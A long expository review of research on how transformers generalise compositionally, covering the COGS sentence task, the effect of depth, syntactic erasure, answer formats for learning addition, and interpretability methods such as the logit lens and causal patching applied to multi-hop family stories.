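Bruns also thought that adding the 328 sentences to the training data might teach the transformers to skip nouns after prepositions in general, and so improve their performance on modified subjects. They averaged 22%, which is not significantly different from 19.7%. The 328 examples may have been too few, but there is no sign that the models learned a general rule from them.

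### From a possible solution to a learned one

Bruns's program proves by construction that a method without trees exists and that a suitable transformer could carry it out. It does not show whether training would ever lead a transformer to this method. Bruns mentions an example from Chiang and Cholak (2022), who built a transformer by hand that can tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, although in their experiments a transformer could not learn to do so.

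Weiss and colleagues did find trained transformers whose attention resembled their RASP programs. One model, which counted how many different tokens had the same frequency, reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns that closely matched the program's, but they had trained it to imitate those patterns as well as to give the right answers. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the match between programs and trained models varied from task to task and was only partial for reversing a string. If the match can fail for a two-line program, it would be unwise to assume it for one with 19 patterns, five sequences of tags and a long set of output rules.

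Part of the gap between 92.2% and 19.7% may come from a difference in network size. The trained transformers had only two encoder layers and two decoder layers, and Bruns's program may need more. Weiss and colleagues can work out from a program how many layers and attention heads are sufficient to run it, but Bruns was not yet able to do this for his.

Bruns also supplied the word classes himself. His dictionary already lists "hedgehog" as a common noun like any other, so the program's perfect scores on the lexical splits are no achievement. He argues that a transformer could learn such classes in its word vectors, and points out that BERT's earliest layers contain information about them. That is plausible, but BERT is pretrained, while the transformers in his comparison had to learn both the classes and the patterns from COGS.

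Since this is a preprint by a single author, it would be good for someone else to repeat the error analysis, ideally including the answers that contain several errors. The claim that a flat solution exists needs less corroboration, because anyone can run the program.

### Would a deeper model learn the tree?

Using more than two layers did not improve scores on modified subjects. A transformer exchanges information between positions once per layer, so to build a tree it may need at least as many layers as the tree has levels. Bruns tried three and four layers in each stack, which also made the models larger, and they scored 16.2% and 19.3%.

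The separation of depth from size is the main purpose of a larger study by Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*. They built models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, and within each group they made the feed-forward layers narrower as they added more of them, so that the total stayed the same. The models first learned from web text and then trained on each task. These are some of the results for the largest group:

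| Layers | COGS | COGS without variables | Active to passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 82.2% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 71.9% | 89.8% |
| 6 | 75.1% | 83.1% | 18.8% |
| 8 | 75.2% | 82.6% | 84.3% |
| 32 | 78.8% | 79.7% | 90.2% |

The first few layers greatly improve performance on COGS, and further layers add little. When the researchers scored the two types of split separately, they found that depth had mostly improved the lexical scores. Even the deepest of the largest models systematically failed on new structures. This agrees with Bruns's result and makes it much less likely that the models fail simply because they have too few layers.

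Deeper models also predict text better and fit the training task more closely, and either could have produced the gains. Petty and colleagues therefore compared models at points in pretraining when they predicted text equally well, and again at points when they had the same loss on in-distribution data. Deeper models still generalised better on COGS in both comparisons, though only up to about six layers in the first. So depth itself seems to have some effect, but it doesn't seem to help much with structure.

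The middle column shows results for the same sentences with the simpler formulas that Qiu and colleagues introduced. Performance generally levels off after two to four layers instead of four to six, so some of the depth that COGS appears to require is needed to write the formulas rather than to understand the sentences.

The last column is the best evidence on the other side. In this task, a model turns "our vultures admired her walrus above some zebra" into "her walrus above some zebra was admired by our vultures". The designers meant it to distinguish models that use syntax from those that rely on word positions, and depth made a large difference. The scores are erratic, though, with the six-layer model getting 18.8% and the four- and eight-layer models getting more than 80%. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, so it is hard to say how much depth is needed. A high score on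 this task also doesn't show that a model uses a tree, for the same reason as before.

### Removing syntax from a trained model

All the evidence so far comes from models' outputs. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, instead changed a model's internal states. They trained a transformer with three encoder and three decoder layers from scratch on two tasks, translating English into Japanese and into logical forms. In the training data, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects. In one test they modified subjects, and in the other they modified indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat".

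They suspected that part of the network might generalise better than the whole. To find such a *subnetwork*, they learned which of the model's weights to switch off, without changing the others.

| Task | Network | Modified indirect objects | Modified subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Whole | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Japanese | Best subnetwork | 91.4% | 57.0% |
| Logical forms | Whole | 55.3% | 0.1% |
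| Logical forms | Best subnetwork | 91.2% | 12.4% |

The whole network scored zero on modified subjects in Japanese too, so the failure did not depend on numbered variables. The scores on indirect objects are much higher than the 13% in Bruns's experiment, perhaps because only some of the test sentences place the modifier between the two objects.

The subnetwork scores should be read with some caution because Kumon and Yanaka used half of the generalisation set to decide which weights to switch off and the other half for testing. This gave the subnetworks information about the new structures, although the method is supposed to find existing abilities rather than teach new ones.

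#### What the removal showed

Kumon and Yanaka then erased syntactic information from the model's internal states with a method called LEACE. It alters the states so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen property from them, while changing as little else as possible. They applied it to every layer in turn, erasing either *constituency* (where phrases begin and end) or *dependency* (the grammatical relations between words).

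Erasing all the constituency information reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero on both tests. Erasing all the dependency information had the same effect for logical forms, but not for Japanese. A classifier could still recover the Japanese translations of individual words almost as well as before, so the erasure had not simply broken the network, and the transformer evidently used syntactic information.

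However, a model can use syntactic information without building a tree. Bruns's flat program also has to find where "the cake" begins and ends, and which noun is the agent. Erasing this information would therefore make a transformer running that program fail too. The experiment rules out a model that ignores syntax, but it can't distinguish a model that builds a tree from one that uses a flat set of patterns.

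Kumon and Yanaka then erased only the information about modifiers of indirect objects and tested the subnetworks on sentences with such modifiers. They expected a compositional solution to fail completely, but accuracy fell much less than when they erased all constituency information. They conclude that the subnetworks also used a method that doesn't depend on syntax, so the solution is partly non-compositional. In Japanese, accuracy with the modifier information erased had mostly stopped changing after 200 rounds of training, while the intact subnetwork kept improving until round 500. The non-syntactic method therefore seems to have developed first, and the syntactic one more slowly.

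One could question their expectation, because a network that treated every modified noun phrase alike, as the grammar does, might not need to know that a particular modifier belongs to an indirect object. Such a network could still solve the task after the narrow removal because it was compositional. The result shows that the subnetworks had another source for the answer, but it does not show conclusively what that source was.

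For modified subjects, by contrast, erasing the information about subject modifiers lowered the subnetworks' accuracy almost as much as erasing all constituency information, so the subnetworks were apparently using sentence structure when they got these sentences right. When the researchers erased the information about modifiers of direct objects, accuracy on modified subjects rose, especially for logical forms. The subnetworks had associated modifiers too closely with direct objects, the only position where modifiers appeared in training.

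Kumon and Yanaka loosened this tie by adding relative clauses to the training data. The clauses modified both direct and indirect objects, which encouraged the transformer to treat the two alike. Accuracy on indirect objects with prepositional phrases rose by about 40 points in both tasks. Most of the gain disappeared when they erased the information about modifiers of indirect objects, so the better score came with a greater reliance on syntax. Moisio and colleagues got a similar improvement by using more varied noun phrases, but they measured only the scores, so their results don't show whether their models also came to rely more on syntax.

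## Addition: how the written format changes what a transformer learns

Most of the COGS experiments changed the sentences or the training set along with the notation, which made the effect of the notation hard to isolate. That effect looks easier to isolate in addition. A designer can write the answer to 128 + 367 as 495 or backwards as 594, and both strings give the same information to anyone who knows the convention. But a transformer that produces one digit at a time has to solve a very different problem for each string.

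Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a transformer from scratch on sums of two numbers with up to three digits each. They used NanoGPT, a compact implementation of the GPT design, with six layers and about 10.6 million parameters. Every digit and symbol was a separate token.

### One sum in four formats

The plain format is `128+367=495`. The reversed format is `$128+367=594$`, where the answer starts with the units digit. (The dollar signs turn out to matter.)

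In the other two formats, the model writes out some working, or a *scratchpad*, before the answer. The short version gives the digit to write down (A) and the carry (C) for each column, starting with the units:

```
128+367
A->5, C->1
A->9, C->0
A->4, C->0
495
```

The detailed version starts with the number of digits in 128 and in 367, and then has a longer line for each column. This is the line for the tens:

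`[1,2] + [3,6], A=[5], C=1, 2+6+1=9, A->9, C->0`

The brackets at the start hold the digits still to add, `A=[5]` is the answer so far, and `C=1` is the carry from the units. The rest of the line works out the new digit, 9, and the new carry, 0. When no digits remain, the model copies the answer as `4 9 5`.

In the plain format, the model must write the most significant digit first, and that digit can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 999 + 000 is 999, but changing any of the zeros to a 1 raises the total to at least 1,000.

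Someone adding on paper starts from the units instead. If a_i and b_i are the digits in column i, counted from the right, and c_i is the carry into that column, the digit to write down and the next carry are

s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) mod 10

c_{i+1} = 1 if a_i + b_i + c_i ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise.

To compute each digit of a reversed answer, the model therefore needs only two input digits and a carry. It doesn't write the carry, but it can usually infer it from the digit it has just written. For example, a column that adds 8 and 7 and produces a 5 must have carried a 1.

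The argument about plain answers applies to the worst case, and most sums are easier. In a three-digit sum, the units digits affect the hundreds digit only if the tens digits add to exactly 9, which happens in one in ten random sums. A model that didn't use the units digits could still get the hundreds digit right more than 95% of the time.

### Accuracy and training data

The table shows how many training examples the model needed to add new numbers perfectly, or nearly so.

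| Format | Examples needed | Tokens per example | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Not reached (88% accuracy with 10,000) | 13 | – |
| Reversed | More than 4,000 | 15 | More than 60,000 |
| Short scratchpad | 2,000 | 64 | 128,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 1,000 | 281 | 281,000 |

Scratchpads reduce the number of training examples needed but not the amount of text, and the reversed format needs the least text. Elsewhere, the paper says that the reversed format reaches perfect accuracy at around 2,500 examples, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that this format needs more than twice as many examples as the short scratchpad.

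A model trained with a scratchpad can learn to add without using the intermediate steps it writes. Lee and colleagues replaced the digits and carries in the short scratchpad with random ones but kept the final answers correct, and the model still reached full accuracy, although it needed more examples.

They also tested how the models without scratchpads used their own output. They supplied two wrong digits as the start of an answer and checked the third. In the reversed format, the third digit is the hundreds digit. The model got it right 81% of the time and was never off by more than 1. This is what one would expect if the model adds the two hundreds digits and sometimes gets the carry wrong.

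In the plain format the third digit is the units digit, which needs no carry, since 8 + 7 ends in 5 whatever digits come before it. The plain model got it right only 50% of the time, so it had not learned to compute the units digit from the two units digits alone. The test is somewhat artificial, because answers with two wrong digits never occur in training. When only the tens digit was wrong, and only by 1, the plain model scored 99.85%.

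### What the dollar signs did

The comparison between plain and reversed answers is confounded because only the reversed format had dollar signs around each sum. Lee and colleagues had noticed that padding numbers with zeros to a fixed length, as in `112+029=0141`, improved accuracy, and then found that a dollar sign at each end worked just as well. They left the plain format unchanged as an example of conventional data, but tested padding and dollar signs on plain answers in an appendix. The table compares those results with the main result for reversed answers, all with 10,000 training examples.

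| Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain | 88.17% |
| Plain, padded with zeros | 97.74% |
| Plain, with dollar signs | 97.76% |
| Reversed, with dollar signs | 99.97% |

About four-fifths of the 12-point gap between the two main formats disappears once the plain sums have dollar signs too. Reversal still reduces errors from about one in 45 sums to one in 3,000, and the appendix shows that the reversed format also needs fewer examples when both formats have dollar signs. But someone who saw only the headline comparison would overestimate how much digit order contributes to final accuracy.

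The opening dollar sign may help a model add by giving it a familiar start. The training text contained one problem after another, so a sum with nothing in front of it was an unusual input. In another experiment in the paper, a model trained on five operations at once got 88% of additions right when the sum stood alone, but 96% to 97% when a few solved problems came first, even if those were square roots. With a model trained only on plain addition, putting wrong sums first worked almost as well as putting right ones first. If the familiar start explains the dollar sign's effect, most of the plain model's errors had little to do with addition, and putting solved problems in front of sums with dollar signs should bring hardly any further gain.

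### Which sums the model sees

The choice of training sums also matters. If both numbers are picked at random from 0 to 999, only one sum in 10,000 adds two one-digit numbers, and sums with one or two carries are more common than those with none or three. Lee and colleagues therefore used *balanced sampling*. Their set of 10,000 examples contained all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with about 2,500 examples for each number of carries from zero to three.

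With zero-padded plain sums, balancing the training data raised accuracy from 96.2% to 99.7% on two-digit sums and from 95.0% to 98.2% on sums with three carries. Overall accuracy rose only from 97.7% to 98.3% because the test sums were random and included few of these rare cases.

#### Addition as a table with gaps

With reversed answers, the model went from failing to adding almost perfectly as the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 examples. Lee and colleagues relate this sudden rise to *matrix completion*, the problem of filling in the missing entries of a table that has a simple structure. Consider a small addition table with one gap:

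| + | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **2** | 3 | ? | 5 |
| **3** | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Nobody needs to know what the table means to fill the gap. Going from the first column to the second adds 1 in every complete row, so the missing entry is 3 + 1 = 4. In matrix notation, if N is the column of numbers (1, 2, 3) and **1** is a column of ones, the table is

M = N**1**ᵀ + **1**Nᵀ.

This makes it a *rank-2* matrix, meaning that two suitably chosen rows are enough to build all the others. An algorithm for such matrices can complete the whole table once it has seen enough entries, and its success rate also jumps suddenly. (The rule printed in the paper's appendix multiplies and divides neighbouring entries, which suits rank-1 matrices. Here it would give 3 × 3 ÷ 2 = 4.5.)

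For two-digit addition, where the table has 100 rows and 100 columns, both the algorithm and NanoGPT began to succeed at about 1,500 examples. This match doesn't show that NanoGPT completes a matrix. If a number never appears in the examples, its row and column are empty and the algorithm can't fill them. But when Lee and colleagues left 500 of the 1,000 possible numbers out of the three-digit training data, the reversed-format model still got 100% on sums with those numbers.

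The model evidently works with digits as well as whole numbers, but this has limits too. When no training number had a 5 in the units place, accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell to 66%, although the model had seen many 5s in the tens and hundreds places. Someone who knows column addition would not have this trouble, because the procedure treats a 5 the same way in every column.

### Longer numbers

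What the model learned differs much more from the pencil-and-paper procedure when the numbers change length. After training on one-digit and three-digit sums in reversed format, NanoGPT could not add two-digit or four-digit numbers. A model that had learned plain sums with up to seven digits failed on sums with eight.

The detailed scratchpad can fail when numbers are longer than those in training. Asked for 8465 + 3541, a model trained on three-digit addition wrote that `[8,4,6]` has 3 digits and continued without the 5. Even when the researchers supplied all the working with the correct result, 12006, the model copied the result as 1206.

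Lee and colleagues conclude that their models learned a mapping tied to the lengths they had seen, which is more than memorisation but less than a flexible algorithm. That seems fair for these models, but it may not apply to transformers in general, since a model can fail on long inputs because some of its positional embeddings were never trained, as in COGS. Untrained embeddings can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models also failed on two-digit sums, which are shorter than the three-digit sums they had seen.

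*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* has better evidence on this point. In its experiments, each training sequence contained several sums and started at a random position, so every positional embedding got some training. Models still failed on ordinary addition when test examples were only five tokens longer than the training examples.

#### Lining up the columns

According to the paper, a transformer has trouble finding the digits that belong together. To add the hundreds, it has to locate the hundreds digit in both numbers, and the distance between those two digits changes with the length of the numbers. The researchers conjecture that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, solves the task at every length. A RASP-L program can compare positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it can't do arithmetic with them,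 which ordinary addition seems to need.

They therefore put *index hints* in front of the digits, letters that mark which ones belong to the same column. With hints and a reversed answer, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes

`a5b4+a3b7>b1a9`

To write the digit after `b`, the model only has to find the other two `b`s. It can use the same method for numbers of any length, as long as it has a letter for each digit.

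With both hints and reversal, most models trained on sums with more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even in the hardest cases, where a carry runs through the entire sum, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. With hints but without reversal, models generalised to longer random sums, which mostly have short runs of carries, but failed completely on the hardest ones. They solved those too when the training data contained runs of every length. So reversal isn't essential, and the choice of training sums matters much more here than in the three-digit experiments.

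Index hints don't change the answer to an addition problem, but they do part of the addition for the model by lining up the columns. Success with hints shows that a transformer can learn to handle carries at unfamiliar lengths. The earlier failures without hints were still failures at addition, though perhaps not at the part researchers had in mind.

#### Successors

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) combined hints and reversed answers with different ways of encoding position. Models generalised best with FIRE, which encodes the relative positions of tokens, and handled numbers of up to 100 digits. Without hints, every encoding failed. These comparisons use the best of ten training runs, so they don't show how well a typical run generalises.

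Other researchers built the alignment into the model. According to *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026), Cho and colleagues (2024) coupled the positions of digits with the same place value, and McLeish and colleagues (2024) used embeddings that account for a digit's place. A third approach changes how much computation the model does. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes a transformer that repeats the same layers more times for harder problems, and reports better length generalisation on addition than with the baseline methods.

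*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still uses binary addition as its main test, training on numbers with fewer than 20 digits and testing on up to 60. It notes that standard transformers struggle with the task unless they get index hints.

Shintani tested the effect of a sum's layout separately from the size of its numbers. He trained a tiny one-layer model on all 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers, written as `49+07=056`, and it got 92% of them right. When he wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as `049+007=0056`, accuracy fell to 0.08%. Simplified versions of the place-aware embeddings did not help. Only training on the wider layout raised accuracy substantially, to 44%, and that model got only 59% on the original layout.

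The wider layout is three characters longer, so some positional embeddings were probably untrained. We can also infer little about larger models from one this small. Still, zero-padding was one of the details that helped NanoGPT, and changing the padding was enough to eliminate this model's ability to add.

Once the model could handle the layout, it had a different problem with real three-digit sums. It still treated the hundreds digit of the answer as a carry signal, as in two-digit addition, where that digit is always 0 or 1 depending on whether the tens carried. Nothing in the training data contradicted this rule, so it resembles the unintended but consistent rule in ReaSCAN.

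Shintani also shows why a random split is a poor test of addition. The column procedure has only 200 cases (two digits from 0 to 9 and a carry of 0 or 1), so a lookup table of the cases that occur in a random 80% of the two-digit sums solves all the remaining sums.

### Numbers as tokens

A small model that processes one character at a time receives each digit separately. Large language models usually have a *tokeniser* that merges common strings of characters into single tokens. It might split 1284 into 12 and 84, but 1285 into 128 and 5. Digits with the same place value then no longer line up, and a reversed answer may be split into different pieces.

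To avoid this, Lee and colleagues put spaces between the digits when they moved to GPT-2, so that the tokeniser treated all digits alike. GPT-2 then performed well on addition, as it did with single-character tokens. Starting from a pretrained model improved performance further.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 examples per format, with spaces between the digits in the plain and reversed versions. These are the results for Davinci, the largest of the three versions they tried:

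| Format | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34.0% | 84.8% |
| Reversed | 80.9% | 66.0% |
| Short scratchpad | 88.7% | 15.4% |
| Detailed scratchpad | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Reversal helped with addition but hurt subtraction, even though subtraction on paper also starts from the units. Lee and colleagues suspect that the pretrained model first had to unlearn the usual way of writing numbers. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the same problem didn't affect addition. The best format for a model trained from scratch may not be the best for one already trained on millions of sums in ordinary notation.

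### The order in which models learn the digits

The usual argument for reversed answers is that they let the model follow the procedure people use on paper. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, tested whether training proceeds that way. They trained the same kind of NanoGPT model, with 10.63 million parameters, on a million sums of four numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 999. An example in plain format is `349+102+382+907=1740`, and in reversed format the answer is `0471`. They measured the error rate for each digit of the answer throughout training.

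The plain-format and reversed-format models both learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last. A model acquiring the pencil-and-paper procedure step by step should learn them in the opposite order, starting with the units. The reversed-format model even learned more slowly overall than the plain-format one.

That last result seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, but the experiments differ in several ways. Adding four numbers is harder than adding two, and the carry can be as high as 3. Zhao and colleagues drew their numbers at random, so their training data contained almost none of the one-digit sums that Lee and colleagues deliberately included. They also gave the model one sum per sequence, so it normally saw sums with nothing in front of them. The plain format would therefore not have had the handicap it may have had in 2023. Any of these differences could have changed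 which format did better. The order of learning is less sensitive to them, since it was also from high to low for sums of two numbers.

#### Why the highest digit comes first

Zhao and colleagues explain the order by what a model can pick up from simple correlations. They measure these with *mutual information*, which says how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

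where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if X and Y are independent.

Suppose one of the numbers ends in 7 and the others are random. The units digit of the total is then equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, so the 7 alone doesn't help predict it. The same is true of the tens and hundreds digits. But a number in the nine hundreds makes a large total more likely, so its first digit helps predict the thousands digit of the total. This is the only correlation between a single input digit and a single output digit, and the model learns it first.

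The lower digits become easier to learn once the model has some information about the carries. In a sum of two numbers, if one column has a 7 and doesn't carry, its digit in the answer has to be 7, 8 or 9. Zhao and colleagues propose that learning a higher digit gives the model some information about the carry from the column below, which makes that column's digit learnable. During training, the mutual information between the inputs and the model's predictions rose in order from the higher digits to the lower ones, and each rise coincided with a drop in the error rate.

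They also tested this correlation by intervening on the training data. When they replaced the thousands digit in the reversed training answers with a random one, the model failed to learn any of the lower digits, and error rates on those digits stayed around the 90% expected from guessing. The thousands digit comes last in this format, so the model can't have needed to read it before writing the others. The random digits might have disrupted training in general, so they ran a control in which the answers were correct but errors on the thousands digit did not count. Error rates on the lower digits still stayed near 90%.

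Other interventions give less support to the proposed chain, in which each digit depends on the one above it. The model still learned the units when the tens digit was randomised, which is surprising if the chain is right. In plain format, the model also learned the lower digits when the hundreds were randomised, but took about five times as long. The thousands digit clearly matters a great deal, but the rest of the chain is less certain.

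#### What this says about the human procedure

The pattern held with other random seeds, with reversed input numbers, in models of up to about 100 million parameters, and in Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning. Two kinds of scratchpad changed the course of training but did not produce the human order. With two other position encodings, the reversed-format model learned the higher digits but still had not learned the units after more than two million training steps.

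In multiplication by a single digit, the model learned the product's digits from both ends at once, so "highest digit first" isn't a general rule either.

Halfway through training, the model's answers to addition problems resembled estimates. They were often wrong in the last digits but close to the true total, and the typical error shrank steadily. A designer who assumes that a model with 50% accuracy has learned the first half of the pencil-and-paper procedure would look for the wrong intermediate results inside it.

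The order in which a model learns the digits doesn't establish what method the finished model uses. A person can learn to estimate before learning to add exactly, and then use the exact method from then on. Zhao and colleagues also tested finished models on sums in which every column produces the largest possible carry. Models trained to add two numbers got 99.99% right and those trained to add four got 95.17%, so their methods handled carries well. They examined only the models' outputs and predicted probabilities. Finding the method requires analyzing the network's components, as Quirke and Barez (2024) did for addition in a one-layer transformer.

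Copying the method people use can make subtraction harder for a transformer to learn. For 128 − 367, most people would notice that the second number is larger, work out 367 − 128 and put a minus sign in front. Lee and colleagues wrote one detailed scratchpad that did this and another that subtracted column by column and corrected the result at the end, as −300 + 61 = −239. NanoGPT did considerably worse with the first scratchpad. It handled the columns correctly but often misjudged which number was larger.

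## Looking inside models: what controlled tasks let researchers establish

To find out how a model gets its answers, researchers have to read or change its internal states. The order in which a model learns the digits of a sum doesn't show how the trained model adds, and a high score on COGS doesn't show whether a model builds trees. Incidental task details can also distort evidence from internal states.

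### The logit lens

The logit lens applies a transformer's output layer before the last layer has run. If h_ℓ is the state at the last token after layer ℓ, the provisional answer is

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · LN(h_ℓ)).

LN is the rescaling step before the output layer, W_U is the output layer, and softmax turns its scores, or *logits*, into probabilities. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so using the lens amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing.

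*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* uses the lens on short family stories. In one of them, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the text breaks off after "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The next word should be "daughter". Suppose the vocabulary had only three words and the lens gave these scores (the numbers are invented):

| After layer | "own" | "son" | "daughter" | Probability of a family word |
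|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 16% |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 99% |

At layer 12 the top word is "own", so the provisional answer is wrong. But the model already ranks "daughter" above "son", so a researcher who looked only at family words would count the answer as right. The last column is a check on the method, because when the probability there is close to zero, the output layer cannot decode the state and the ranking of the family words means little.

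The lens works better on some models than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens gave no plausible predictions for two open language models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. One difficulty is that a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths. The *tuned lens* corrects for this by training a small translator at each layer to predict the final output. However, the translator then predicts some of what the later layers do, which is a drawback when measuring how much the model has computed by layer 12.

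### Causal patching

The logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable, but not where the information came from. Causal patching can help with that. It needs two inputs that differ in one word:

- **Original:** Ben is Adam's brother. Carl is Ben's brother. Therefore, Carl is Adam's …
- **Changed:** Ben is Adam's brother. Carl is Ben's uncle. Therefore, Carl is Adam's …

The correct answer is "brother" for the original story and "uncle" for the changed one. A researcher runs the model on both stories and saves the states from the original run. She then reruns the changed story, replaces the state at one layer and one token with the saved one, and lets the later layers continue from there. If the model now answers "brother", that state carried the information that distinguishes the two stories.

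The *recovery score* measures how far the answer moves back. Let d be the score of "brother" minus the score of "uncle" at the end of a run. Then

R = max{0, (d_patched − d_changed) / (d_original − d_changed)}.

A value of 1 means that the patch restored the original preference completely. A value of 0 means that it did nothing, or pushed the answer the wrong way. With invented numbers again:

| Run | "brother" | "uncle" | d |
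|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Changed story | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Changed story with one original state | 7 | 5 | 2 |

R = (2 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 5/8, or about 0.63.

Repeating this for every layer and token shows how the information moves through the model. Patching the word "uncle" before the first layer turns it back into "brother", so R is 1. At later layers the same patch works less well, because information from the word has already been copied to other tokens and the patch can't undo that. At the last token, R instead rises from 0 to 1 over the layers as the information reaches it. In between, there may be layers where neither patch has much effect because the information is at another token, perhaps "Carl".

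Patching every layer and token for each relation takes a lot of computing. For a five-hop story of 60 tokens, a model with 36 layers needs 5 × 60 × 36 = 10,800 runs.

### Do longer chains use more layers?

A layer can only use what earlier layers have produced. A model that resolves a chain of relations one hop at a time, without generating intermediate steps as text, should therefore need more layers for longer chains. Two studies from 2025 looked for such an effect in language models and did not find it.

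Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the work of later layers on later tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the network made hardly any difference to later tokens. To compare easy and hard problems, they calculated a *depth score*,

D = Σ ℓ·e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ,

where e_ℓ is the effect of skipping layer ℓ. If the effects in a three-layer model are 6, 3 and 1, D is 1.5, and if they are 1, 3 and 6, it is 2.5. So D should rise if harder problems rely more on later layers. It stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and across the number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions. There were only 20 examples per level.

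Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared Qwen2.5 models on three datasets of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag (everyday language), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and AIME24 (high-school competition problems). They looked for the layer at which the network, on average, stops erasing parts of the residual stream and starts reinforcing what is there. These are their results for the base models:

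| Model | Total layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 46 |

In the two largest models, the switch comes three layers later for mathematics than for HellaSwag, but no later for competition problems than for grade-school ones. Hu and colleagues also tried two measures based on the logit lens, which they acknowledge are unstable. In a small model trained to reason at length, the switch by one of these measures came at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24.

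Neither study is a very sensitive test. The three datasets differ in topic, length and style as well as difficulty. Averaging over a whole answer can also hide an effect, because many tokens in a written solution are easy to predict. If a model can spread a hard problem over many tokens, it doesn't need deep computation for any single one.

#### The CLUTRR experiments

In April 2026, Alicia Curth and three colleagues at Microsoft Research returned to the question in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*. They used the CLUTRR generator to make 100 stories for each chain length from 2 to 10 hops. Each story ended like the one about Elizabeth and Michael, and the answer was always a single token, so the models could not write out intermediate steps. They tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with about 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

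In every pretrained model, family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the network. In most of the smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer regardless of the number of hops, and it never rose much. In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it rose several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Patching showed that information about a relation also left its original token at an earlier layer when the story was longer. The team calls this limited evidence of adaptation, which seems right.

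They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories with two methods. LoRA trained only small additions to the attention weights, while full fine-tuning changed every weight.

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer readable earlier for short chains | Little sign of it | Yes, especially in larger models |
| More layers spent moving information on long chains | Yes | Yes, and more layers overall |
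| Accuracy on stories with 11 to 15 hops | No loss | Lower |

Full fine-tuning gave the clearest evidence of adaptation, but it destroyed the models' general language ability. For GPT-2 Large, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 15.6 to over 1,000 with full fine-tuning but only to 15.7 with LoRA. Some of the smaller Pythia models got much worse even with LoRA. The team suggests that a general-purpose model needs some layers for other work, such as piecing words together from tokens, which leaves fewer for long chains.

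The good LoRA results on 11 to 15 hops may look better than they are. The generator only makes families of three generations, so very long stories have to contain many siblings, and adding a sibling to a chain usually leaves the answer unchanged.

#### Why the studies disagree

The Microsoft team changed both the task and the measures, so either could explain why they found an effect that the 2025 studies did not. In an appendix, they applied measures from the 2025 studies to their own stories, and the results for pretrained models were mixed and varied by model family. A more controlled task was evidently not enough by itself to reveal a clear effect, so at least part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

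The old and new measures agreed for fine-tuned models. Almost all of these models made larger changes of direction in the residual stream on longer chains. Csordás and colleagues had seen something similar in a side experiment, where small models trained from scratch on mathematics used later layers for later steps. So training on a multi-step task seems to produce adaptation fairly reliably. The effect is weak at best in pretrained models, and none of the models in the CLUTRR experiments had more than 14 billion parameters.

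### How the stories shaped the evidence

The team used stories without distractors so that only the chain of relations would make a story difficult. But if each sentence states one relation and every relation is needed, a ten-hop story is also five times as long as a two-hop story. A model that uses more layers for longer texts of any kind would produce much the same result. Adding irrelevant sentences to two-hop stories until they were as long as ten-hop ones would help separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of hops. The CLUTRR generator can already add such sentences.

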